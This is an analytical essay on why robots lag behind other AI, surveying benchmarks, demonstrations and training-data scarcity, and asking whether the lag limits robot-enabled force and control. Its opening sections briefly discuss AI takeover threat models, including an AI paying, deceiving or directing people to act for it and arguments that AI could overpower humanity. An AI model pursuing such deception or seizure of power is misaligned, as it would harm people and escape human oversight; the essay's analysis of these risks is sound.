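# Why robots lag behind other AI, and whether the lag limits robot-enabled violence and control

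## The claim to be judged

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved very quickly at producing text, computer code and images. Robots have improved too, but those that handle objects in ordinary buildings still fail at tasks a child does without thinking. The *robotics lag* is the gap between physical tasks and tasks done inside a computer in how well AI performs and how fast it improves.

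Some people draw a conclusion about safety from the lag. If robots struggle with doors and dishes, they reason, then robot armies, robot police and an AI with physical power of its own must be far off, and governments can attend to other dangers first. Set out in parts that a reader can test separately, the inference runs as follows:

1. AI improves more slowly at physical tasks than at tasks inside a computer.
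2. Violence and coercive control at scale need the physical skills that lag. (Coercive control means making people obey by force or its threat, as in policing, detention, occupation or repression.)
3. The lag will last long enough to matter.
4. So the lag limits what states, small groups or AI systems can do by force.

Premise 1 can be measured, but rough estimates leave room for argument. *The Industrial Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, and the efficiency of robot technology doubles perhaps every one to four years. Robots clearly lag if their doubling time is four years, but if it is one year, they improve at almost the same speed as AI and differ only in their starting point.

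Premise 2 concerns particular tasks. A machine doesn't need hands to drop an explosive on a house, but it probably needs them to arrest the person inside. Robots could therefore be far behind at housework but barely behind at the tasks that some kinds of force require.

Premise 3 needs a standard for judging how long a delay is, because ten years is long for a government facing an election but short for one negotiating a treaty. The premise also covers two delays: the time until a robot works and the time until there are enough of them. As Forethought points out, a developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as training ends, but manufacturers would need years to produce millions of humanoid robots (robots with arms and a roughly human shape, on legs or a wheeled base), even with a perfected design.

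Finally, the conclusion groups together actors that the lag would limit in very different ways. A state already has soldiers and police. A small group plotting a coup usually lacks them, so loyal machines would change its position most. An AI system has no body, though it might pay, deceive or direct people to act for it.

getAbstract, a publisher of book summaries, gives the popular form of the inference when it condenses the thesis of Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's *Rebooting AI* (2019) to the remark that robots cannot turn doorknobs, let alone enslave humans. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay against predictions of AI apocalypse, relies on the same weakness in physical action, using the example of a villain too frail to perform one physical act without a machine or an accomplice. The journalist Timothy B. Lee holds a more careful version. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't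 Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, he puts the chance that AI could sustain itself without any human labour within 20 years at under 10%, largely because physical things take longer than software. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Holden Karnofsky also opposes the inference, arguing in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that even AI of only human ability could overpower humanity by quickly growing to rival it in numbers and resources. The dispute does not simply divide people who fear AI from people who don't. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan regards superhuman AI reasoning as a myth, but in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he calls the idea that robotics is too hard to worry about "false comfort".

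### What a robot has to do

Suppose the police want a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and bring out a laptop from a desk upstairs. This is routine for an officer with a search warrant.

A robot needs sensors, typically cameras and gauges that measure the angles of its joints. It also needs a *robot policy*, the program that turns what the robot senses into movements, usually a trained neural network. Actuators, mostly electric motors, carry out those movements, and a battery must power everything until the job is done. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, divide the work into layers: perceiving the surroundings, understanding the task and its context, planning, and turning the plan into physical action. An error in one layer can spoil every layer after it. For example, a robot that mistakes a closed laptop for a book may pick up the wrong object even if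 its grasp is perfect.

Progress in language models helps with some of these layers more than others. A language model can guess that laptops tend to sit on desks, but that ability doesn't provide the motor voltages that move an arm, as Lambert (2023) stressed in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*. Developers have tried to combine such knowledge with motor control in *vision-language-action models*, which are robot policies built on a model pretrained on images and text. They take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was an early example.

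Opening the front door shows how much the last layer involves. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a policy called DoorMan for a humanoid robot with 29 joints in its body and 14 in its hands. The policy uses images from an ordinary colour camera and readings from the robot's joints to set new target positions for the motors to track 50 times a second. The robot has to find the handle while its head is moving, turn it against a spring, follow the arc of the door and stay upright while the door pushes back. DoorMan learned to do this in simulation, where the software randomly varied the doors' size, weight, colour and lighting. It then succeeded in 83% of attempts to open real doors that it had not encountered in training.

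That is a good result, but the test was narrow. The robot started one metre in front of the door and finished one metre beyond it. The doors had lever handles or push bars, and the robot did not have to pick or force a lock. If fetching the laptop took five steps, each as likely to succeed as getting through the door, and the robot had no second tries, it would succeed about 39 times in 100.

To get the laptop out, the robot needs three physical skills. *Navigation* means moving a machine from place to place without collisions, on the ground, in water or in the air. The robot uses it to travel up the street and through the rooms. *Locomotion* means controlling a body's own movement, such as walking, running or balancing, which the robot must do to climb the stairs. *Manipulation* means grasping, moving, assembling or otherwise changing objects, which here include the door handle, the desk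 drawer and the laptop.

A machine can be good at one of these and very bad at another. The delivery robots Lee describes in his debate with Cotra are wheeled boxes that navigate pavements at four miles an hour but cannot grasp anything. A small flying drone could reach the house and look through the windows but could not open the drawer. According to Xue and colleagues, engineers got humanoid robots to do kung fu and backflips before they got them to open doors using only camera input.

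Manipulation has not always come last, either. Moravec (1984), in *Mobile Robots*, noted that several industry societies defined "robot" to mean a manipulator. The company Unimation had begun making programmable arms for spray painting and spot welding in the early 1960s, when the most advanced mobile machines were laboratory devices that resembled toys. One of these, the Johns Hopkins "Beast", searched the halls for the black cover plates of electrical outlets so that it could plug itself in. Factory arms could succeed early because a factory can present the same part in the same position every time. A robot in a stranger's house needs *transfer*, meaning success with objects, places or tasks on which it was not trained. The lag is much more in manipulation with transfer than in manipulation as such.

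Who controls a robot is separate from what its body can do. A robot is *autonomous* at a task if it can perceive, decide and act without a person controlling it at the time. In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot remotely. The same humanoid can work either way, and Xue and colleagues compared the two on the same doors with the same body controller. Experts with more than three months of full-time practice, wearing virtual-reality headsets, got the robot through in 80% of attempts, while people with less than a day's practice managed 60%. When acting autonomously, the robot did slightly better than the experts and finished between 23% and 32% faster than the human operators. An adult would almost never fail to get through such a door in person, so much of the operators' remaining difficulty must come from the robot's body and the awkwardness of steering it remotely.

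This relates to an old disagreement about whether robots mainly lack good bodies or good minds. Moravec wrote in *Robots Among Us* (1999) that engineers could already build adequate bodies for manual work, but not the minds. Cotra tends to agree today, while Lee points to hands, energy use and the cost of repairs. Premise 3 is fragile if Cotra is right, because a software improvement can spread to every existing robot at once, whereas each improvement would have to be manufactured if Lee is right.

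A robot can be autonomous even if its computer is elsewhere. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that DoorMan's policy ran on a desktop workstation. Such a robot acts without a human operator but still depends on a connection. A teleoperated robot also needs a person to operate it, so a government that sent teleoperated robots into a thousand houses would keep its officers out of danger but would still need people willing to steer the robots.

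### Moravec's paradox

Long before DoorMan, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to expect that machines would handle paperwork more easily than housework. He observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that engineers would struggle, and might never manage, to give a machine even a one-year-old's skills in "perception and mobility". This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox.

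Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had about a billion years to get good at sensing the world and surviving in it, and the large sensory and motor parts of the human brain are a result. People see and walk so well that they do not notice how hard it is. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec argued that it feels hard because humans have not mastered it yet, though it may not be very hard in itself. His earlier essay, *Robots That Rove*, argued from the history of animals that intelligence seems to follow from mobility.

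Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this explanation captures something important but is incomplete. Basic communication is a very old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds that natural selection will have refined a skill only if the skill is old and doing it better greatly improved survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions.

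Erdil then estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. A person reaches the age of 30 in about 10^9 seconds, so a human "training run" takes between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. Leading AI systems already use at least that much computation, and much more data than any person takes in. If their learning methods were also as good as the brain's, they would be superhuman. Because they fell short at many tasks, Erdil infers that the brain must have better methods for some things, and expects to find those methods where natural selection acted longest and most strongly. Abundant training data can make up for worse methods, which is why AI became good at language early. If this is right, the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should take longer to automate than programming. Erdil calls this account speculative and offers it as one signal among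 several.

Nobody has tested the theory rigorously. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) comes closest in scale, scoring 19,000 job tasks on four factors from Erdil's essay, such as how much data exists and how widely human performance varies. It rates management and science as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. But AI models assigned the scores, and no robot attempted any of the tasks. The index shows what the theory implies for the labour market but doesn't test whether the theory is true of machines.

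Narayanan goes further and doubts that there is a pattern to explain. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and researchers ignore them as dull. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and researchers mostly leave those alone too. With both groups removed, the remaining tasks will show an inverse relation whether or not the full sample would. He concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on. Money may also shape the pattern. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a discussion on a forum for roboticists, quotes the view that robotics has lagged partly because it attracts fewer people and less investment.

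His objection doesn't affect premise 1, because one can compare progress in robotics with progress in coding without a general law about what is easy for AI. It weakens premise 3, where people use the paradox to argue that whatever is hard for robots now will stay hard. Computer vision used to be a standard example of a problem that was easy for humans and hard for machines, but object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. The main scientific ideas behind that improvement dated largely from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out.

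Moravec's wording is also hard to apply today. His famous sentence names perception and mobility, but not manipulation, which is the skill now holding back household robots. Computer vision has since had its breakthrough, and humanoids can do backflips. The doorknob is a dated example too. Earlier robots had opened doors with the help of scripts, special sensors or human operators, and by December 2025 a humanoid was doing it from camera images alone.

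Moravec himself expected capable robots within decades. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalled that *Mind Children* had forecast humanlike performance on $10,000 personal computers within forty years, which would mean about 2028. He thought his nearer predictions had held up well with "one big exception", the absence of mobile robots to help around the house. He then predicted multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010, and warned that his schedule was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run. Given this record, the rule of thumb cannot settle how long the lag will last.

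The assessment therefore has to first measure the lag task by task, then look for its causes, because these determine how long it can last. It then has to work out what each kind of force requires of a machine and check the answer against the war in Ukraine, repression and coups, and scenarios in which an AI takes power.

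## Measuring how far robots are behind

A robot can be reliable but slow, or fast but unable to handle any object missing from its training. Evaluators therefore use several measures, and the same robot can score near human level on one and far below it on another.

*Success rate* is the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the task. It is easy to misread because it depends on what the tester chose to try. DoorMan's 83% covers doors with lever handles and push bars, so it doesn't measure how well the robot would handle a round knob. Some testers also publish a score for partial progress, which is higher than the full success rate.

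Converting a success rate into *hours between failures* shows how often an operator would have to deal with a failure. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates from interviews with roboticists that warehouse picking robots are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that picks 360 items an hour would fail three or four times an hour at 99%, but only about once every three hours at 99.9%, so one attendant could look after ten times as many robots.

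*Speed against a human* matters less than people tend to assume. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot four times slower than a person would do five hours of human work, and one 2.5 times slower would match a person's eight-hour shift. Someone who is out all day may not mind a robot taking half an hour over the laundry. Slowness is a bigger handicap when the robot is handling something that moves or resists.

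*Transfer* measures whether a robot can apply what it has learned to new situations, and it is the measure developers report least often. *Length of task* measures the longest job an AI can complete, based on how long the job would take a person.

*Commercial deployment* shows that a customer found a robot's combination of reliability, speed and cost acceptable, but not how often the robot fails. For example, Stanford University's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, describes a Figure AI humanoid that spent 11 months at a BMW plant, running for more than 1,250 hours and loading more than 90,000 parts. That is about 26 hours a week, but the figures don't include a failure rate. Deployment also depends on wages, safety rules and how much failure a customer will tolerate, and an army may tolerate more than a car maker.

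All of these figures are expensive to collect. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that testing requires either large-scale simulation or real robots, and that someone has to reset the scene after each attempt with a real robot. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* favours tournaments such as RoboArena, a community service that ranks robot policies much as chess federations rank players. Tournaments need fewer tests, but a ranking only shows which policy is better, and the best may still be too poor to use. Some teams have gamed RoboArena by volunteering to judge other policies and leaving many of the assigned comparisons unfinished.

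### How fast each field improves

The lag is partly a difference in how fast robots and other AI improve, and measuring that difference requires a common scale for software and physical tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, attempted to provide one. It uses the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a human professional takes. METR's earlier work had found that the horizon on software and research tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024.

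To see whether other fields behaved similarly, METR took nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and measured or estimated how long people need for the tasks in each. It then fitted a curve in which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor. On METR's own software tasks that factor is about 1.8, so an AI with a horizon of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks and about 35% of two-hour tasks. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed the same factor and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. It warns that any single estimate made this way is noisy.

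Horizons for mathematics contests, science questions and programming were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and they doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Progress was slower in driving, where METR estimated that the horizon for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that drives while a person supervises, doubled about every 20 months.

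METR needed a different method for driving, so it used a public website that collects owners' reports of how far the car goes between *disengagements*, when the human takes over. It weighted city and highway miles equally and converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, with an average of *k* minutes between them, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to one half when *t* = *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*, so a car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a 50% horizon of about 69 minutes.

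Small differences in doubling time grow into very large differences in ability. At the driving rate of one doubling every 20 months, a time horizon doubles 1.8 times in three years, which is about a 3.5-fold gain. At one doubling every four months, it doubles nine times, a 512-fold gain. Two skills that both started with a one-hour horizon would end at three and a half hours and 512 hours (about 13 working weeks). At the slower rate, a 512-fold gain would take 15 years. However, the result depends heavily on the exact rate. Doubling every six months, which is also within METR's range for software and reasoning, gives only a 64-fold gain over the same three years.

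The 20-month figure comes from driving and doesn't measure the speed of robotics in general. Driving is navigation, and a car has to avoid touching things, so progress on the road may be a poor guide to progress in handling drawers and laptops. An hour of driving is also an unusual hour-long task because it mostly repeats the same few minutes, whereas in an hour of programming, later work builds on earlier work.

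Other flaws make the figure too pessimistic, or at least unreliable. Owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. Most importantly, Tesla is probably not the leader. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the data needed for the calculation.

Newer data on driving mostly measure how much the services are used. According to Stanford HAI, Waymo had about 2,500 robotaxis and 450,000 trips a week by late 2025. Rides with Apollo Go, a Chinese service, rose from 1.5 million in 2022 to about 11 million in 2025, roughly doubling every year. Safety records come closer to measuring skill, because a company can add cars without improving how they drive. Waymo's own figures up to September 2025 show 8 collisions between vehicles at intersections with reported injuries, where human drivers would have had 198 over the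 same miles and areas. These services operate mostly in good weather, and people off-site can take over.

Computer use, another field in METR's comparison, was about two years behind programming and mathematics in March 2025. Stanford HAI's 2026 report gives a top score of 66.3% on OSWorld, the main benchmark for computer use, up from about 12% and within six percentage points of human performance. This shows that a field can start far behind and catch up fast, although computer use happens entirely in software, where each attempt takes few resources.

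### Fourteen tasks, one by one

METR's scale is of little use for household or factory work, so an assessor has to look at particular tasks. Rivière and Denain assessed 14 such tasks in February 2026. They counted only robots that act autonomously, which excludes most industrial robots because these follow scripts or human operators. For each task, they judged the best robot of any shape on its reliability, speed, cost and how well its skills transferred.

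| Task | Rating | What robots had done by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey or inspect underwater | Production deployment | Commercial vehicles work without divers, one of them down to 300 metres |
| Pick and place varied items | Production deployment | Arms handle fragile and heavy goods in working warehouses |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Wheeled, four-legged and flying robots serve customers in small zones |
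| Carry a person through a building | Pilot deployment | Wheelchairs take passengers between floors at an airport, perhaps on fixed routes |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | A humanoid reached about 95% accuracy for an hour, four times slower than a worker |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | One company reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
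| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | A robot did every part of the job, reportedly in unfamiliar homes, but often needed a second try |
| Connect cables inside a computer case | Significant limits in lab | Robots plugged connectors into exposed ports but never tried the cramped case |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Robots used keys and laced shoes, three to five times slower than people |
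| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Different robots loaded dishwashers and wiped counters, but none did the whole job |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Robots carried bags but did not remove them from an indoor bin or close them |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | A humanoid poured water, some of it onto leaves and the floor |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot held planks in place while a person did the screwing |
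| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Robots made single items, such as an omelette, with a good deal of human help |

Robots were doing all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but only one of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to tolerance for error. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking is the exception because the task is simple and the owner can design the building around the robot.

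Some cases fall between the warehouse and the home. Robots from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and its model once folded napkins for 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug in connectors on flexible cables at human speed with 99% reliability. Both companies' robots handle the same few kinds of object all day.

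Robots rarely transferred their skills to new objects or places. The best examples came from the start-up Physical Intelligence, whose robots folded 50 unfamiliar garments in a new home and tidied bedrooms in homes absent from the training data. Even in these cases, nobody had tested many of the changes that occur in an ordinary home, such as a nearly full dishwasher or food dried onto a plate.

The ratings partly depend on how strict each task's definition is. The cooking robot must learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, whereas the picking robot is allowed to work in a building arranged to suit it. The table also makes robots look more capable than any single robot is, because it combines the best results of many machines. No one robot could do everything in the table's upper half, while one police officer can drive to a house, search the bedroom and carry out a box.

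### Two scores that came from simulation

Journalists and others often cite two robot scores from Stanford HAI's report: 89.4% on RLBench, up from about 48% in 2022, and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K. In the report's highlights, Stanford HAI contrasts the two, stating that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks" but do far better in predictable laboratory settings. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, then wrote on the technology site eWeek that humanoids fail roughly 88% of household tasks.

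The body of Stanford HAI's chapter describes both benchmarks as simulations, so neither number came from robots working in actual houses. The household tasks are "real" in the sense that researchers chose them by asking people what they wanted robots to do.

The difficulty of the tasks explains the difference in scores. RLBench uses 18 short tasks, such as picking up or stacking objects, and gives the robot policy 100 demonstrations of each. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 long activities in which a simulated robot must move around a home and handle several things in turn. The 2025 competition used 50 of these activities. The winning team had a full success rate of 12.4%, and scored about 26% with credit for partial success.

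The two scores are therefore evidence that longer jobs are much harder, which fits what Rivière and Denain found on real machines. They don't measure the difference between a laboratory and a home. Real robots might do worse than 12.4%, since policies often lose performance when they leave simulation, but the competition ranked only the teams that chose to enter, and others might have scored higher. RLBench is a better record of progress, because the test stayed the same while failures fell from about 52% to under 11% in three years. With success rates near 90%, however, it can't show much further improvement.

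### The Humanoid Olympics

Another way to measure progress is to list tasks that robots cannot do yet and see when they succeed. The roboticist Benjie Holson did this in September 2025 in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. A robot sports competition had disappointed him, and he argued that people care more about chores. He also warned against treating laundry folding as a sign of general ability, because it suits current techniques unusually well. He listed 15 tasks in five events, with bronze, silver and gold medals. The tasks included going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key and peeling an orange.

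Holson told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) appeared in December, after three and a half months, and reported most of the list done. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) counts ten completed tasks, and Scientific American counts eleven. The company's post describes ten tasks done within the rules. It also describes an orange that the robot peeled with a tool, which the company did not count as a success but which is probably the eleventh.

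For each task, the company took an existing vision-language-action model and trained it further on examples of people steering the robot through the task. Most tasks used under nine hours of data. The sock task used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours. For comparison, the company gave the same further training to a vision-language model with no earlier training on robot data. That model completed none of the tasks and made only 9% of the progress towards them, so the broad robot training clearly helped.

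The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and made 72% of the possible progress. They took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, according to Understanding AI. Some of the tasks were also easier than Holson's versions. In his list, published by IEEE Spectrum, he wanted a key ring dropped into the robot's hand, but Physical Intelligence let the robot pick the key up from a table.

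In January 2026 Holson published a harder list of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. It includes catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet, opening a granola bar and taking a rubbish bag out to the kerb. The rules allow robots ten times as long as a person takes, which is 46 minutes for the duvet. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of the 15 tasks.

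This is weaker evidence of a stall than it may seem, because companies have no duty to enter a blog's challenge whose prize is a medal. Work on the first list also continued. In April 2026, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported a claim by the Chinese firm Xingdong Era that its robot had peeled an orange without a tool 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with one. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives similar figures, but they appear to be the company's own. If the claim is true, a robot has done one of the four tasks that Holson listed as unclaimed in January.

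### How to read a robot demonstration

Most public evidence about robots consists of videos that the robots' makers chose to release. Holson requires entrants to send a video without cuts, but he has given up asking for normal speed because companies would not comply. To judge a video, a viewer needs to know who was controlling the robot, whether the footage is complete and at normal speed, how many attempts failed, and whether the robot had practised with the same objects.

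The easiest thing to miss in a robot demonstration is whether a person is controlling the robot. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event. According to Understanding AI, it is fairly clear that people were operating them remotely. If so, the event showed that the robot's body could serve drinks, but it gave no evidence that the software could. A robot may also be autonomous only part of the time. Loki Robotics, whose machines have cleaned offices and campuses in eight-hour shifts, acknowledges that many unusual situations needed a remote operator.

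Video editing can hide a robot's slowness and its failures. Rivière and Denain found bedroom-tidying videos that ran at up to ten times normal speed. The speed of another company's clip varied so much that they could only estimate how slow the robot was. They gave more weight to Figure's package-sorting video because it ran for an hour without a cut.

Preparation done to help the robot is harder to spot. In the furniture demonstration, somebody had added handles to the last plank so that the robot could grip it. In one company's cooking videos, people had already peeled and chopped the ingredients. At a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that Understanding AI visited in May 2026, a Galbot robot took around 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and the company had to train it separately on every new product.

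Physical Intelligence's video of a robot opening a lock with a key shows how to combine these checks. The robot acted autonomously, which is the most important point in its favour. It was about five times slower than a person, and the company's average over all its Olympic tasks implies many failed attempts. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. The video is good evidence that a robot can learn to open one lock from a few hours of examples, but not that a police robot could take a stranger's keys and unlock their house.

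Athletic feats can also mislead because, even when genuine, they can test the wrong skill. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. A year earlier the fastest robot had needed more than 20 seconds, so top speed more than doubled. Robots also became more autonomous. Most of those in the 2025 games were under remote control, according to Open Magazine's *The Robot Olympics* (2026).

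But the sprint tested locomotion on a flat, clear track. Several runners, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, some gave off sparks, and staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) contrasts the sprint records with the robots' struggles at practical tasks such as hammering nails, which is also on Holson's list of unsolved tasks. For the same reason, Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, was more interested in events with no human Olympic equivalent, such as bricklaying and picking up beans with tweezers, than in the running.

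Running and dancing are easier for robots to master than handling objects, because the ground barely changes in response to the robot, while a bag of crisps changes shape as soon as a gripper closes on it. When robots set a half-marathon record in April 2026, the researcher Alan Fern told Scientific American that the basic principles of robot walking had been around for some time and that the improvement came from engineering and investment. The robots that ran without a human pilot followed a known route.

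### Reasons to think the lag is smaller

Some of the apparent lag comes from unequal tests. METR measured software and reasoning with benchmarks, which it expects to be easier than real work in the same field, but it measured driving on real roads. If it had tested an AI programmer on months of ordinary work at a company, the gap with driving might well have been smaller. METR does not know how large this effect is, or whether it changes the rate of improvement as well as the level of performance.

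The first Humanoid Olympics are stronger evidence, because Holson chose the tasks before anyone had solved them and Physical Intelligence had no say in the choice. He is an expert and was trying to pick tasks that would soon become possible, but his estimate was more than a year too late. He had assumed that robots would need a sense of touch to use a key or spread peanut butter, but the company's robots managed with cameras alone, judging force partly from how far the knife bent and squashed the bread. The tasks were short and the robots unreliable, but the result is a reason to be cautious about predicting that robots will lack a particular physical skill for years.

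Progress elsewhere in AI also shows signs of carrying over to robots. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how well general AI models supervise a vision-language-action model that moves a robot arm. Earlier models interfered and made the arm perform much worse. The best current ones still reduce its performance slightly on tasks it can do alone, but they produce a net gain on some tasks it can't do alone. If this continues, each improvement in general models could make existing robots somewhat more capable without changing their bodies.

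These findings cast more doubt on the claim that robots improve slowly than on the claim that they are currently behind. No robot in any of the tests came close to an adult's ability to walk into an unfamiliar room and handle whatever is there. Holson, who now expects useful home robots much sooner than he did, told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different. He said each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

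## Why training data is scarce

If Holson's estimate is right, the supply of data could determine how long the robotics lag lasts. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. No similar record of robots at work existed, so developers have to produce most of that data themselves.

### How a vision-language-action model learns

Training usually starts with a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to connect pictures with words. Developers add a part that outputs movements and train it on demonstrations.

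Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* explains the most common way to make a demonstration. A person steers the robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and the movements that follow. Each moment of the recording can become a training example for *imitation learning*, in which the model receives the images, joint positions and instruction and predicts the next movements. The training software measures how far the prediction is from what the robot did, then slightly adjusts the model to reduce the error.

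Simple imitation goes wrong when a task has several correct solutions. If half the demonstrators reach around a vase on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements goes straight into the vase. Many recent models avoid this through *flow matching*. During training, the network receives a blend of the recorded movement *a* and random noise *ε*, given by *tε* + (1 − *t*)*a* with *t* between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the difference *ε* − *a*. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps until a movement remains. Depending on the noise, the robot can go left or right, but it rarely takes the average path. Developers then often train the model further on a particular task, as Physical Intelligence did for the Humanoid Olympics.

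The internet supplies the data that the vision-language part of a robot's model needs, but very little for the part that controls movement. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, point out that web collections of text and images contain no robot actions, no sensor readings over time and no interaction with the physical world. A cookery video shows someone cracking an egg, but it doesn't record the angles of their fingers or the force of their grip. Even if it did, a robot with a two-pronged gripper couldn't directly copy the finger movements.

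Text needs no such additions because the model learns by predicting each word from the words before it, and the passage already contains the correct word. One page therefore provides hundreds of examples. According to Construction Physics, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of good, accessible text was about 300 trillion tokens.

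Code also has the advantage that a computer can test it in seconds. Developers can reward a model for code that passes, so the model can improve through its own attempts, using only computing time. Robots can learn by trial and error too. Around 2016, Google ran an "arm farm" in which robot arms practised grasping and a system scored whether they had picked something up. But each attempt took time on a physical robot, and most chores, such as cleaning a kitchen, are harder for a computer to score than a grasp.

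### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in the journal Science Robotics, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset from teleoperated robots held about one year of work and took under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset of equal size would take about 100,000 years.

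Goldberg counted text and images in the editorial, but only text in an interview with the trade publication The Robot Report (*Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025). Text alone comes close to his figure. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* (Arriaga, Adam and colleagues, 2025). At 250 words a minute, a person reads roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, so reading Llama 3's training text would take 780 million hours, or 89,000 years of reading day and night.

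Many robots collecting data at once could close the gap of 100,000 years, or 876 million hours, much sooner. If 10,000 robots each work 20 hours a day, they collect 73 million hours a year and close it in 12 years. A fleet of 100,000 would need about 14 months. The 100,000-year figure reflects how fast people were collecting data in 2025, so a forecast has to estimate how fast that rate will grow.

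It also assumes, without good reason, that an hour of reading is equal to an hour of robot work. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 pictures, far more raw information than 20,000 tokens of text, but most are almost identical to the one before. Arriaga and colleagues caution that tokens and robot demonstrations cannot be compared one to one.

Robots might need less than 876 million hours, because they start from models that already know a good deal about objects and instructions. People certainly need less, since a 30-year-old has lived for about 263,000 hours, including sleep, and can handle whatever is in an unfamiliar room. But Goldberg thinks robots need more data than language models because physical work is more complex. According to Arriaga and colleagues, the need could grow quickly because a robot has to cope with combinations. With 100 tasks, 100 kinds of room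 and 100 kinds of object, there are a million combinations, more than a developer can demonstrate. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how many of them a robot can work out from the others.

Comparing datasets by hours alone can also mislead, because hours differ in quality. Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Robot Data Factory* that the shortage is of well-recorded experience, in which a developer can match what the robot sensed to what it did and what happened as a result. A failed attempt can be valuable if the recording shows why it failed. They have built a facility to collect such data but have not yet tested how much its recordings improve learning.

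### Where robot data comes from

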